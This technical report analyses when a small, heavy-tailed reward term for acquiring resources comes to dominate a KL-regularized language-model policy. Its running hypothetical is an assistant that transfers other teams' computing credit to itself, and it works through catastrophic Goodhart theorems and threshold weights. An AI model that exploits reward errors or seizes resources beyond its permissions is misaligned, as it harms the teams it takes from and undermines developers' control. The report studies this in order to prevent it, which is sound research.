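# When a small, heavy-tailed reward for acquiring resources dominates a KL-regularized policy

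## Background: rewards, reference policies and heavy tails

A modern language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores come from a second model fitted to people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with, hoping that a model close to a well-behaved one will also behave well. But the model can still behave badly when some minor part of the reward takes rare but enormous values.

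A hypothetical assistant runs data-processing jobs for a company. Its developer scores each run from 0 to 1 for the quality of the work and, to discourage waste, adds a thousandth of a point for every dollar of computing credit left in the assistant's account at the end. An ordinary run ends with about one dollar, so the bonus is only about 0.001 points. But the assistant's permissions let it transfer other teams' credit to itself, $10,000 in all, and before reinforcement learning began the model did so in one run out of 10,000. Such a run earns a bonus of 10 points, ten times the best possible score for the job. The question is whether training with a penalty for straying from the model's initial behavior produces an assistant that does its jobs or one that collects credit.

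### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and therefore to every complete answer. The reference policy, written π0, is the trusted starting model, and the penalty discourages the new policy from moving away from it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reference policy is typically the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned to imitate good answers. In the example, π0 seizes other teams' credit with probability 0.0001, which is the base probability, p.

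The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved from π0. For each output y, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, then average over the outputs that the new policy produces:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

KL divergence is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Suppose training raises the probability that the policy seizes credit from 0.0001 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. Seizures become 1,000 times more likely, a log-ratio of 6.91, and ordinary runs become slightly less likely, a log-ratio of −0.105. The divergence is the average of these log-ratios weighted by the new probabilities, 0.1 × 6.91 − 0.9 × 0.105, or 0.60 nats. A policy that seizes credit half the time is 3.91 nats from the reference, and one that always does so is ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats away. Because of the logarithm, a behaviour ten times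 rarer would need only 2.3 nats more to become certain. The divergence would be infinite only if the behaviour's base probability were exactly zero.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging over the reference policy's outputs instead would give only 0.10 nats for the same move to 10%, since π0 almost never produces the outcome whose probability changed most. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, the version in the RL objective penalizes a policy for putting probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference. It is also easy to estimate by sampling answers from the policy, adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens under each model, and subtracting.

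### Penalty and budget

In the penalty form, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β KL(π‖π0)

where U is the total reward, E[U] is its average under the new policy, and β is the penalty strength, in points of reward per nat. The objective comes from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Kappen and Todorov, who worked on it in the mid-2000s, and dates its use on language models to 2019.

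Lambert gives a fixed β of 0.05 for open-instruct, a public training codebase. At that value, an assistant that always seizes credit incurs a penalty of 0.05 × 9.21 = 0.46 points and collects a bonus of 10. Even if it neglects every job, it scores about 9.5 points, while the reference policy cannot average much more than 1. If only $100 of credit were available, the bonus would be 0.1 points, less than the penalty, and always seizing credit would score worse than keeping the reference policy.

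The budget form replaces the penalty with a fixed upper limit, maximizing E[U] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ K. A budget of one nat lets the assistant seize credit in a little over 15% of runs, however much credit is at stake. Under a penalty, a larger reward justifies a larger divergence, whereas a budget limits the divergence to K, though the best policy may use nearly all of K on seizures. Some training schemes fall between the two. Lambert recounts that the first team to apply RLHF to language models chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it. The controller raised β by 2% whenever the measured KL was 20% or more above the target, and lowered β in the same way when the KL was too small. Later practice went back to a small constant β, or to none.

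The usual reason for keeping a policy close to the reference policy is that a reward model is reliable only on the kind of output it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this reason and adds that language quality is known to be reasonable near the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which performance on the true objective began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large. A second reason is to limit forgetting, since with β = 0 the objective does not depend on the starting model, and training can erase its existing abilities.

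However, the KL penalty does not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it confines the policy to a smaller region, where the policy still maximizes the same faulty reward.

Many recent training recipes omit the penalty. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 language model's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, include neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, Lambert's own project to train agents to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0. Lambert says developers omit the penalty partly because they now rely more on rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to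 over-optimization than learned reward models. This is reassuring about errors of judgement in the reward, but less so about the bonus in the example, because a program can verify an account balance and, with β = 0, nothing in the objective offsets the gain from a seizure.

### What makes the term small

The total reward in the example has two parts:

U = V + εX

V is the main reward, which measures performance on the intended task. X is the resource payoff, which grows with the resources or power acquired, here the dollars of credit. X is multiplied by a small weight ε, here 0.001. Kwa and colleagues split the reward almost the same way, as V + X, but their X is the error in a reward model, meaning any gap between the score and what the developers want. A payoff for resources that nobody wants the assistant to collect is one such error. Making the weight explicit lets us ask how small the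 error's share has to be before it stops mattering.

The value of ε depends on the units of X, so a small ε doesn't guarantee that the term is small. If the developer counted credit in cents, ε would drop from 0.001 to 0.00001 and the reward would be the same. The average contribution under the reference policy, ε times the mean of X, must therefore also be small compared with the differences in V. The example meets this condition, because the reference policy's runs end with about $2 of credit on average, half of it from the one run in 10,000 that contains a seizure, and the bonus therefore averages 0.002 points. The developer would probably think the average was even smaller, since a sample of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no seizure, which would give an estimate of 0.001.

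Both conditions concern typical or average runs. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective also depends on extreme runs, because it multiplies each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) that a quantity X exceeds x, for large x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential. Formally, Kwa and colleagues require that e^(tx) P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability falls at least exponentially fast.

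Four standard distributions show the difference. The Gaussian is the bell curve, taken here in absolute value. The exponential describes waiting times for events that occur at a constant rate. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. The Pareto distribution is a power law, here with P(X > x) = 1/(2x²). Each has a median of one unit, so typical values are similar in all four. The last two columns give the KL divergence of a policy that always exceeds a given level, which is the natural logarithm of one over the distribution's probability of exceeding that level.

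| Distribution | Tail | Chance of exceeding 10 units | Chance of exceeding 100 units | Nats to always exceed 10 | Nats to always exceed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | light | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻⁹⁹⁰ | 24.9 | 2,279 |
| Exponential | light | 1 in 1,024 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 6.9 | 69.3 |
| Lognormal | heavy | 1 in 94 | 1 in 485,000 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Pareto | heavy | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 5.3 | 9.9 |

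The exponential distribution looks fairly similar to the two heavy-tailed distributions at 10 units but very different at 100. Under the exponential distribution, each further unit of payoff adds 0.69 nats, so the bonus and the penalty both grow linearly, and if ε is below 0.69β the penalty exceeds the bonus at every large payoff. Under the Pareto distribution, doubling the payoff adds only 1.39 nats, whether from 10 to 20 or from a million to two million. The bonus grows in proportion to the payoff but the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so for any positive ε, however small, the bonus exceeds the penalty once the payoff is large enough.

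The tail matters in the same way to optimizing imperfect measures in general. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the strength of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. If the tail is long, optimizing the measure can harm the goal.

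The relevant tail is that of X when the reference policy produces the outputs, so the same bonus can be heavy-tailed for a model that occasionally obtains a large transfer and light-tailed for one that never does. Real payoffs are also finite. A model with a finite context window can handle only finitely many texts, and as Kwa and colleagues note, a distribution over a finite set is bounded and so cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They count it as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. For a bounded payoff, the infinite tail is replaced by the cap M, the largest reachable resource payoff, which is $10,000 in the example.

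### Power as an end and as a means

A system might seek power, including resources, as an end in itself (intrinsic power-seeking) or as a means to another goal (instrumental power-seeking). Most of the literature is about instrumental power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the usual idea that resources and other forms of power are useful for a very wide range of final goals, meaning goals that an agent values for their own sake. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this idea for a standard mathematical model of sequential choice, in which certain symmetries of the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend towards power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that power being useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue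 it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it. The term εX avoids this dispute because it rewards holding credit whether or not the credit helps with any job, and so plays the role of an intrinsic drive. Any help that extra credit gives with the jobs themselves belongs in V. Whether a model could acquire such a drive through training without this term in its reward is a separate question.

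In this report, the small term dominates when the policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives resource-seizing behaviour a probability of at least one half. This depends on the weight ε, the penalty strength β, the tail of the resource payoff or its cap M, and the base probability p. The developer sets ε and β but has to estimate the payoff's tail and the base probability, which depend on the environment and the reference model.

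## Writing down the optimum and checking that it exists

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has an exact formula. It gives output y the probability

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the reference policy's outputs:

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(U(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and the resulting policy is the exponential tilt of π0. The formula only works if Z is finite, but a heavy-tailed resource payoff makes Z infinite for every positive weight on that payoff.

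### Deriving the formula

The derivation needs no calculus. For any candidate policy π, the objective is a single sum:

E[U] − β KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) [ U(y) − β ln( π(y)/π0(y) ) ]

Rearranging the definition of π* gives π0(y) = Z π*(y) exp(−U(y)/β). Substituting this for π0(y) in the sum makes the rewards cancel, which leaves

E[U] − β KL(π‖π0) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. So the maximum is β ln Z, and only π* reaches it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in much the same way and states the condition that Z must be finite. Z is always finite if there are finitely many outputs or if the reward has an upper limit.

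As a check, suppose there is no credit bonus and half of the reference policy's runs score 1 while the other half score 0. With β = 0.05, the tilt multiplies the probability of each successful run by e²⁰, about 485 million, before rescaling. Z is then about 243 million, and β ln Z is 0.965. The optimum succeeds practically every time, so it earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035 points. The net is 0.965, which matches β ln Z.

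Only differences in reward matter. With the bonus restored and ε = 0.001, an extra dollar of credit raises a run's relative probability by 2%. An extra $1,000 raises it by a factor of e²⁰, the same increase as doing the job perfectly instead of failing it.

The formula is much older than language models. *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma* (Rodríguez Gálvez) traces it to the physicist J. W. Gibbs in 1902 and the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan in 1975. Kappen and Todorov reached it independently in control theory, and according to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as an instance of Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior, exp(U/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models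 with human preferences* (2024), adds that maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the trained policy to that posterior, as the identity above also shows.

In Bayes' rule with discrete data, the likelihood of an observation is a probability, so it cannot exceed one and the posterior always exists. The factor exp(U/β) takes the place of the likelihood here but has no such bound, so the optimum may not exist.

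### Why a heavy tail leaves no optimum

In the running example V lies between 0 and 1, so exp(V/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β). The main reward can therefore change Z by a limited factor only, and Z is finite exactly when the reference average of exp(εX/β) is finite. Write E0 and P0 for averages and probabilities under the reference policy. For any level x, the runs with payoffs above x each contribute more than exp(εx/β) to that average, so

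E0[exp(εX/β)] ≥ exp(εx/β) P0(X > x)

By the definition of a heavy tail, the right-hand side goes to infinity as x grows, for any positive ε/β. The left-hand side does not depend on x, so it must be infinite. Z is therefore infinite unless the weight is exactly zero, no matter how small ε is or how large β is.

Taking one unit to be a dollar, the Pareto distribution from the table in the background section has probability density 1/x³, so a payoff near x contributes exp(εx/β)/x³ to the average. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this contribution shrinks until x reaches $150 and grows from there on. Reducing the weight ε to 0.0001 moves the turning point to $1,500 but does not remove it. Z can also be infinite when the mean and variance are finite, as with the lognormal distribution.

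If Z is infinite, no policy is best. Among policies that never collect more than some limit m, the formula works and the best value is β ln Z(m), where Z(m) includes only the runs with payoffs up to m. Z(m) grows without bound as m rises, so for any policy with a finite score, another policy scores higher. The best policy under the limit m collects less than a fixed amount x with probability at most Z(x)/Z(m), which falls to zero as m rises. The small term therefore dominates once m is large enough, whatever its weight. A real assistant has a largest reachable payoff M, so an optimum exists and the size of the weight matters again.

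Researchers in finance had met the same difficulty. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) considered a decision-maker who distrusts a probability model of losses and calculates the worst average loss over all models within a fixed KL divergence of it. This is mathematically the same as finding the policy with the highest reward under a KL budget. They showed that if the original model has a lognormal, power-law or similar heavy tail, then however small the budget, some models within it have infinite average loss.

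Under the reference policy, the Pareto payoff exceeds x with probability 1/(2x²). If that probability were 0.71/x instead, it would fall slowly enough to make the average payoff infinite, and the KL divergence from the reference distribution would be only 0.31 nats. A policy that follows this second distribution in 1% of runs and the reference policy in the rest is at most 0.0031 nats from the reference, and its average payoff is still infinite.

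### Exponential and Gaussian payoffs

With a light tail the weight does make a difference. Suppose that the payoff has an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that P0(X > x) = exp(−λx). Then

E0[exp(εX/β)] = λ / (λ − ε/β)

which is finite only while ε is below λβ. If X is also independent of V, payoffs in the optimum still follow an exponential distribution, but at the lower rate λ − ε/β. With a median payoff of one dollar, the limit on the weight is the 0.69β found in the background section, or 0.035 when β = 0.05. At half that limit the average payoff is double the reference policy's, and at 99% of the limit it is a hundred times as high. At the limit itself the optimum ceases to exist.

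A Gaussian payoff with standard deviation σ gives a finite Z at every weight. If the payoff is independent of V, the optimum shifts its distribution up by εσ²/β and leaves the width unchanged. With ε = 0.001, β = 0.05 and a standard deviation of $10, the average payoff rises by $2. With a standard deviation of $1,000, it rises by $20,000, or twenty standard deviations, and nearly every run under the optimal policy collects an amount that the reference policy would practically never collect. An optimum can therefore exist and still be harmful, so in the Gaussian case the developer also needs εσ/β, the shift in standard deviations, to be small.

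### Large rewards at a small divergence

When the tail is heavy, there is no best policy, and Kwa and colleagues prove that some high-scoring policies are almost indistinguishable from the reference policy. Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target mean and any positive limit on the KL divergence, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds the target and whose divergence from the first is below the limit.

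The proof constructs such a distribution after subtracting a constant from the payoff so that its reference mean is zero. Let c be a number above the target and t a level larger than c. The construction raises the probability of exceeding t to c/t without changing the relative probabilities among values above t or among values below t.

The mean rises because probability c/t − P0(X > t) has moved from values that average less than zero to values that all exceed t. The increase is therefore at least

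t × (c/t − P0(X > t)) = c − t P0(X > t)

When the reference mean is finite, t P0(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, so in the limit the new mean is at least c.

The KL divergence has one part for the values above t and another for the rest:

KL = (c/t) ln( (c/t) / P0(X > t) ) + (1 − c/t) ln( (1 − c/t) / P0(X ≤ t) )

The second part goes to zero because both probabilities in it approach one. The first part is at most (c/t) ln(1/P0(X > t)). Under a heavy tail, for any positive a, P0(X > t) exceeds exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than a·t, so the first part is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the first part goes to zero too.

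The table applies this construction, with c = $100, to the Pareto and exponential payoffs, both of which have a median of $1. The average payoff rises from $1.41 under the reference policy to about $201 in every Pareto row, and from $1.44 to about $101 in every exponential row.

| Level t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence, Pareto payoff (nats) | KL divergence, exponential payoff (nats) |
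|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 1.13 | 69.0 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 0.135 | 69.3 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 0.0158 | 69.3 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0018 | 69.3 |

For the exponential payoff, making t ten times larger also makes the logarithm ten times larger, which cancels the decrease in c/t. For the Pareto payoff, the logarithm barely grows, so the divergence shrinks almost in proportion to c/t. The mean can even rise as the divergence shrinks. In an illustration by Kwa and colleagues, the payoff follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, and the new chance of exceeding t is 1/t^0.8. As t increases, the mean grows without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero.

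Theorem 2 covers light tails, for which a bounded KL divergence means a bounded average, and the average returns to its reference value as the divergence goes to zero. The upper bound follows quickly from the formula for the best value. For any policy at a divergence of d nats and any positive number s,

E[X] ≤ ( d + ln E0[exp(sX)] ) / s

and a light tail guarantees that some s makes the right-hand side finite. For the exponential payoff, a divergence of one nat allows at most 3.15 times the reference average, and 0.01 nats at most 1.15 times.

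By the same bound, the average of the main reward V, which lies between 0 and 1, can move by at most √(d/2), or 0.03 points for the policy in the last row of the table. Kwa and colleagues combine the two theorems to get their main corollary: if V is light-tailed and the error makes the total reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose total reward goes to infinity while their main reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. A small weight does not prevent it, because εX is heavy-tailed whenever X is. If the weight is divided by ten, c must be ten times larger to give the same bonus, and a larger t then brings the divergence back down.

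However, these policies rarely seize anything. The one in the last row exceeds $1,000,000 in one run out of 10,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The small term accounts for nearly all of its gain in reward but does not dominate, because seizures are so rare. Kwa and colleagues describe such policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They expect that under a penalty the reward and the divergence would more likely both go to infinity, which might let V rise without limit too. As the limit m rises, the policies do move in that direction, towards seizing resources in every run, but in the running example V cannot rise above 1.

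Under a fixed KL budget, Kwa and colleagues think V probably ends up near its reference level. In their toy model, training can adjust the quality of the answers, how often the policy exploits the error in the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use up divergence, so the policy must either exploit the error less often or give up some quality. Once the reward is large, giving up quality reduces it far less than exploiting the error less often would. This argument is about which policies would score well, and Theorem 1 proves only that certain policies exist. Neither shows whether training would find such policies, since it can only reinforce runs that it has sampled.

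### From payoffs to policies

Theorem 1 assumes that the probabilities of payoffs can be changed directly, but a language model can only change the probabilities of tokens. Theorem 3 extends the result to environments where each state is the text so far, each action appends one token, and the expected reward depends only on the finished text. If the reward is heavy-tailed under π0 and has a finite mean, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some token-by-token policy has a mean reward above the target while staying within the limit.

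The proof applies the earlier construction to whole texts. It multiplies the probabilities of texts with reward above t by one factor and those of all other texts by another. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two distributions over texts is no larger than the divergence between the two distributions over rewards. The policy then gives each next token its conditional probability under the new distribution, given the text so far. Multiplying these conditional probabilities recovers the new distribution exactly.

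The last step needs deterministic transitions, where each action leads to exactly one next state. Suppose instead that another department occasionally grants the assistant a random amount of credit, with a Pareto tail, regardless of what the assistant does. The payoff is heavy-tailed under π0, but no policy can raise its average. Reweighting whole runs would make large grants more common, which the assistant cannot do. The tilt formula also needs deterministic transitions if y stands for a whole run.

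Text generation meets the condition, since appending a token to a text has only one possible result. The credit-collecting assistant meets it only in part, because it also receives responses from other systems. Its case depends on the tail of the expected payoff given the assistant's own choices. The argument carries over if every transfer it requests goes through, since its choices then determine the payoff, but not if large payoffs are mostly luck.

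### What light tails guarantee

Theorem 4, the encouraging one, assumes that the error and the main reward are both light-tailed, that V has no upper limit, and that the total reward has a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the average of V under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β falls towards zero. The formal statement omits independence between V and X, but Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that the theorem requires it.

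The published proof does not establish this. It splits the optimum's runs at the median reward and shows that the overall average of V is at least half its average over the lower-reward runs plus half the overall average. It then assumes that the overall average is infinite in the limit, which is the claim to be proved. Without that assumption, the inequality shows only that the overall average of V is at least its average over the lower-reward runs.

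Exponential tails also count as light, but if the error is exponential with rate λ, the optimum exists only when β > ε/λ. The theorem as stated sets ε = 1 and lets β go to zero, which is a problem because there is no optimum once β falls to 1/λ.

Both problems disappear under somewhat stronger assumptions, namely that V and X are independent under the reference policy and that their tails fall faster than every exponential, as Gaussian tails do. Then Z is the product of E0[exp(V/β)] and E0[exp(εX/β)], and the tilt acts on V and X separately, so the average of V under the optimum is the same as it would be without the resource payoff. As β falls, this average rises towards the highest value V can take, or without limit if V is unbounded above.

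Even in this form, the theorem protects only the main reward. With a Gaussian payoff, the average of X rises by εσ²/β, which also goes to infinity as β falls to zero. So an assistant could do its jobs perfectly and still take more and more credit from other teams.

### Errors that depend on the main reward

Independence is unlikely in the running example. A run that spends time transferring credit has less time for the job, so large payoffs probably go with poor work. Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate the assumption, and they give a counterexample to show that it is hard to weaken. In the counterexample, V has a standard normal distribution. The error X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error looks harmless because it is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V.

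They optimize by keeping only outputs whose total reward exceeds a threshold and then raising the threshold. If the error were independent of V, the average of V would go to infinity. They report that it goes to 0 in the counterexample, but the correct limit is 1. The outputs with the highest totals have a large error, and among those outputs a higher V makes it easier to pass the threshold, so V is pushed to the top of its range from −1 to 1. The counterexample still works, because the average of V stops at 1 instead of growing without limit.

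As β goes to zero, the exponential tilt gives the same limit of 1 if the error has its full weight. If the weight is below one half, the runs outside the range dominate and V goes to infinity, so making the term small solves the problem for this light-tailed error.

Optimization can also be harmful when the error depends on the true value. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023) describes an error whose size grows very quickly as the true value gets worse. The error is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the score is still right on average for every true value. But selecting high scores then mostly selects terrible outcomes that happened to receive a large positive error, which is worse than choosing at random.

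Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat dependent errors more systematically, again by raising a threshold on the score. When the goal and the error are jointly Gaussian and the goal has the larger variance, the goal keeps rising whatever their correlation. The exponential tilt gives the same result, because it shifts the average of V by (Var(V) + Cov(V, εX))/β, which is positive whenever V has the larger variance. The variance of εX shrinks with the square of ε, so the condition always holds when ε is small enough.

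In their heavy-tailed case, by contrast, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error tends to be larger when the goal is lower. In one version, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Raising the threshold to 100 brings the average goal down to about 0.0001, and raising it further drives the average toward its minimum of zero. This does not conflict with Theorem 2, which keeps V near its reference level only when the KL divergence is small, because selecting outputs that pass a threshold of 100 takes about 9.2 nats. At that divergence, the effect on the main reward depends on how good the outputs with extreme errors are, which the tail alone does not determine.

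### When the main reward is heavy-tailed too

All of this assumes that the main reward V is bounded or light-tailed. In some tasks it is heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a trading agent. V alone then makes Z infinite, so the objective has no optimum even without the resource payoff.

A reader of the theorems asked what V and X would converge to in this case. A coauthor replied that it could be anything, because the KL divergence hardly restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. Theorem 1 applies to both V and X, so some low-divergence policies have enormous main rewards, some have enormous errors, and some have both. Predicting which to expect requires a further assumption about how V and X are related and how the optimization selects outputs.

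*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) analyzes the case in which V and X are independent and optimization keeps only the outputs above a rising threshold. If one tail is sufficiently heavier than the other, the quantity with the heavier tail goes to infinity and the other returns to its ordinary average. If the tails are equally heavy, a very high total comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X, with equal probability.

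The weight affects these odds. If V and X each exceed x with probability proportional to 1/x², with the same constant, then at a weight of 0.001, X accounts for only about one in a million of the highest totals. But if X has the heavier tail, a smaller weight only raises the threshold above which X dominates.

The author expected errors to have the heavier tail in practice, partly because Goodhart's law is common and partly because reinforcement learning that exploits a faulty reward often reaches very high values. The reader thought the two tails might be about equally heavy, and concluded that without independence almost any outcome is possible. That conclusion is fair for V when both tails are heavy. It does not extend to a bounded main reward, because the proof that Z is infinite, and that resource-seizing runs take over as the limit on payoffs rises, does not depend on V and X being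 independent.

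## Calculating the weight at which a capped payoff takes over

In a real system the largest reachable resource payoff, M, is finite, so an optimum always exists and a small enough weight makes the resource term harmless. How small the weight has to be depends on M, the penalty strength β, the base probability p and the task reward lost in a seizure.

### The odds of seizing resources

Divide the possible runs into those that seize resources, which have total probability p under the reference policy, and ordinary runs, which have probability 1 − p. Suppose for now that every seizing run collects M, that every ordinary run collects nothing, and that seizing runs score c less on the main reward. The exponential tilt multiplies each run's probability by exp(U/β) and divides it by Z. Z is the same for all runs, so it cancels when we divide the probability of seizing by the probability of not seizing:

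odds of seizing = p/(1 − p) × exp((εM − c)/β)

The logarithm of the odds starts at ln(p/(1 − p)), which is very negative for a rare behaviour, and rises by one for every β points of net reward. Seizures reach a probability of one half when the log-odds are zero, which happens when

εM = c + β ln((1 − p)/p)

Dividing the right-hand side by M gives the threshold weight. The bonus for a seizure must offset both the lost task reward and a penalty of β points per nat for the behaviour's rarity.

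For the credit-collecting assistant with β = 0.05, the rarity of seizing credit subtracts 0.46 points, the same as the earlier penalty for always seizing credit. If seizing credit does not affect the quality of the work, the threshold weight is 0.46/10,000, or 0.000046 points per dollar. The developer's weight of 0.001 is 22 times as large. To hold seizures to half of all runs at a weight of 0.001, the developer would have to raise β to 1.09, which would also block much of the intended learning. A policy that starts out succeeding at half its jobs would reach only 72%, instead of practically all.

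Real runs vary in quality within each group, and c then becomes

c = β ln( E0[exp(V/β) | ordinary run] / E0[exp(V/β) | seizing run] )

The value of c can be much smaller than the difference in average scores, because an average of exponentials depends mainly on the best runs. Suppose that half of the ordinary runs succeed but only one in 20 of the seizing runs does. The average scores differ by 0.45 points, but c is only 0.05 × ln 10, or 0.115 points, because the tilt favours the seizing runs that also succeed. The threshold weight rises only to 0.000058. If seizing credit always makes the run fail, c is 0.965 points and the threshold weight is 0.00014, still only a seventh of the developer's weight.

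*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a special case of the formula in which correct answers earn 1 point and incorrect ones earn 0, so the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1/β. Relative probabilities among the correct answers, and among the incorrect ones, stay as they were in the reference policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) has the same threshold condition in a model where an automated judge overrates a few rare bad outputs.

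Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the tilt on groups of responses from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model. In one task, the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next. In the other, it chose which of 12 checkpoints to visit next in a physics problem. Song and Zhu estimated the model's initial choice probabilities from 4,096 samples per starting point, trained it for eight rounds, and compared the change in each probability with the change the tilt predicted. The correlation was 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem.

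The agreement is partly due to a fitted value of β. In both tasks, the value that matched the data was more than three times the nominal one, so training had moved the model less than the exact optimum would. Tripling β also triples the threshold weight for a behaviour that does not reduce task reward. Because the model had at most seven options at each step, the experiment does not show how well the formula works for extremely rare behaviours.

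### A one-in-a-billion behaviour

Suppose the reference policy seizes resources once in a billion runs, a seizure has a payoff of one million units and loses no task reward, and β = 0.1. To offset this rarity of ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats, the resource term must add 0.1 × 20.7 = 2.07 points to the reward for a seizure. The threshold weight is therefore 2.07 in a million. At this weight, the resource term adds only about two billionths of a point to the reference policy's average reward, but the optimal policy seizes resources in half of all runs.

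| Weight ε, in millionths | Share of the threshold weight | Probability of seizing resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 50% | 0.003% |
| 1.66 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 1.87 | 90% | 11% |
| 2.07 | 100% | 50% |
| 2.28 | 110% | 89% |
| 2.49 | 120% | 98.4% |
| 4.14 | 200% | all but one run in a billion |

When c is zero and p is small, the odds of a seizure at a fraction f of the threshold weight are p raised to the power 1 − f. At half the threshold, the odds are the square root of p, about one in 32,000. At twice the threshold, they are 1/p, so ordinary runs are as rare as seizures are at zero weight.

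The threshold is proportional to β and inversely proportional to M, but it depends on p only through a logarithm. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, at one in a trillion, the threshold weight would rise by only a third, to 2.76 in a million. Underestimating M by a factor of two is a worse mistake than underestimating p by a factor of a thousand, because it makes the calculated threshold twice the true one. The effective β can also be lower than the value the developer set. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference policy to the current one between rounds of training leads to the same optimum in round i as a penalty of β/i, which also divides the threshold weight by i.

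### How sudden the takeover is

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe changes of this kind in terms of free energy, which in physics combines a system's energy with its entropy. Here negative reward corresponds to energy and β to temperature. From the log-odds of two responses, they conclude that training can seem to change behaviour suddenly, because once the reward gap or β crosses a threshold, probability can move rapidly to responses that the reference policy seldom gives. They classify such a change as "tail reweighting" rather than the creation of a new capability, since the model could already produce the behaviour and training only makes it common.

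They also caution that not every jump is a genuine phase transition, and the odds formula supports this. For any finite M and any positive p, the probability of seizing resources is a smooth function of the weight, which becomes a step only in the limit as p goes to zero. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 nats of log-odds for any p, but the distance from the starting point to the threshold is ln((1 − p)/p) nats, which grows as the behaviour gets rarer. If seizing resources loses no task reward, the range of weights over which the probability rises from 10% to 90% equals 48% of the threshold weight when p is one in 10,000, 21% when it is one in a billion, and 6% when it is 10⁻³⁰.

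So a developer who raises the weight gradually gets only a little warning. The probability of the one-in-a-billion behaviour reaches one in 1,000 at two thirds of the threshold weight. A developer who inspects 1,000 runs at each setting would probably see no seizures at 60% of the threshold, a couple at 70%, and about 500 at the threshold itself.

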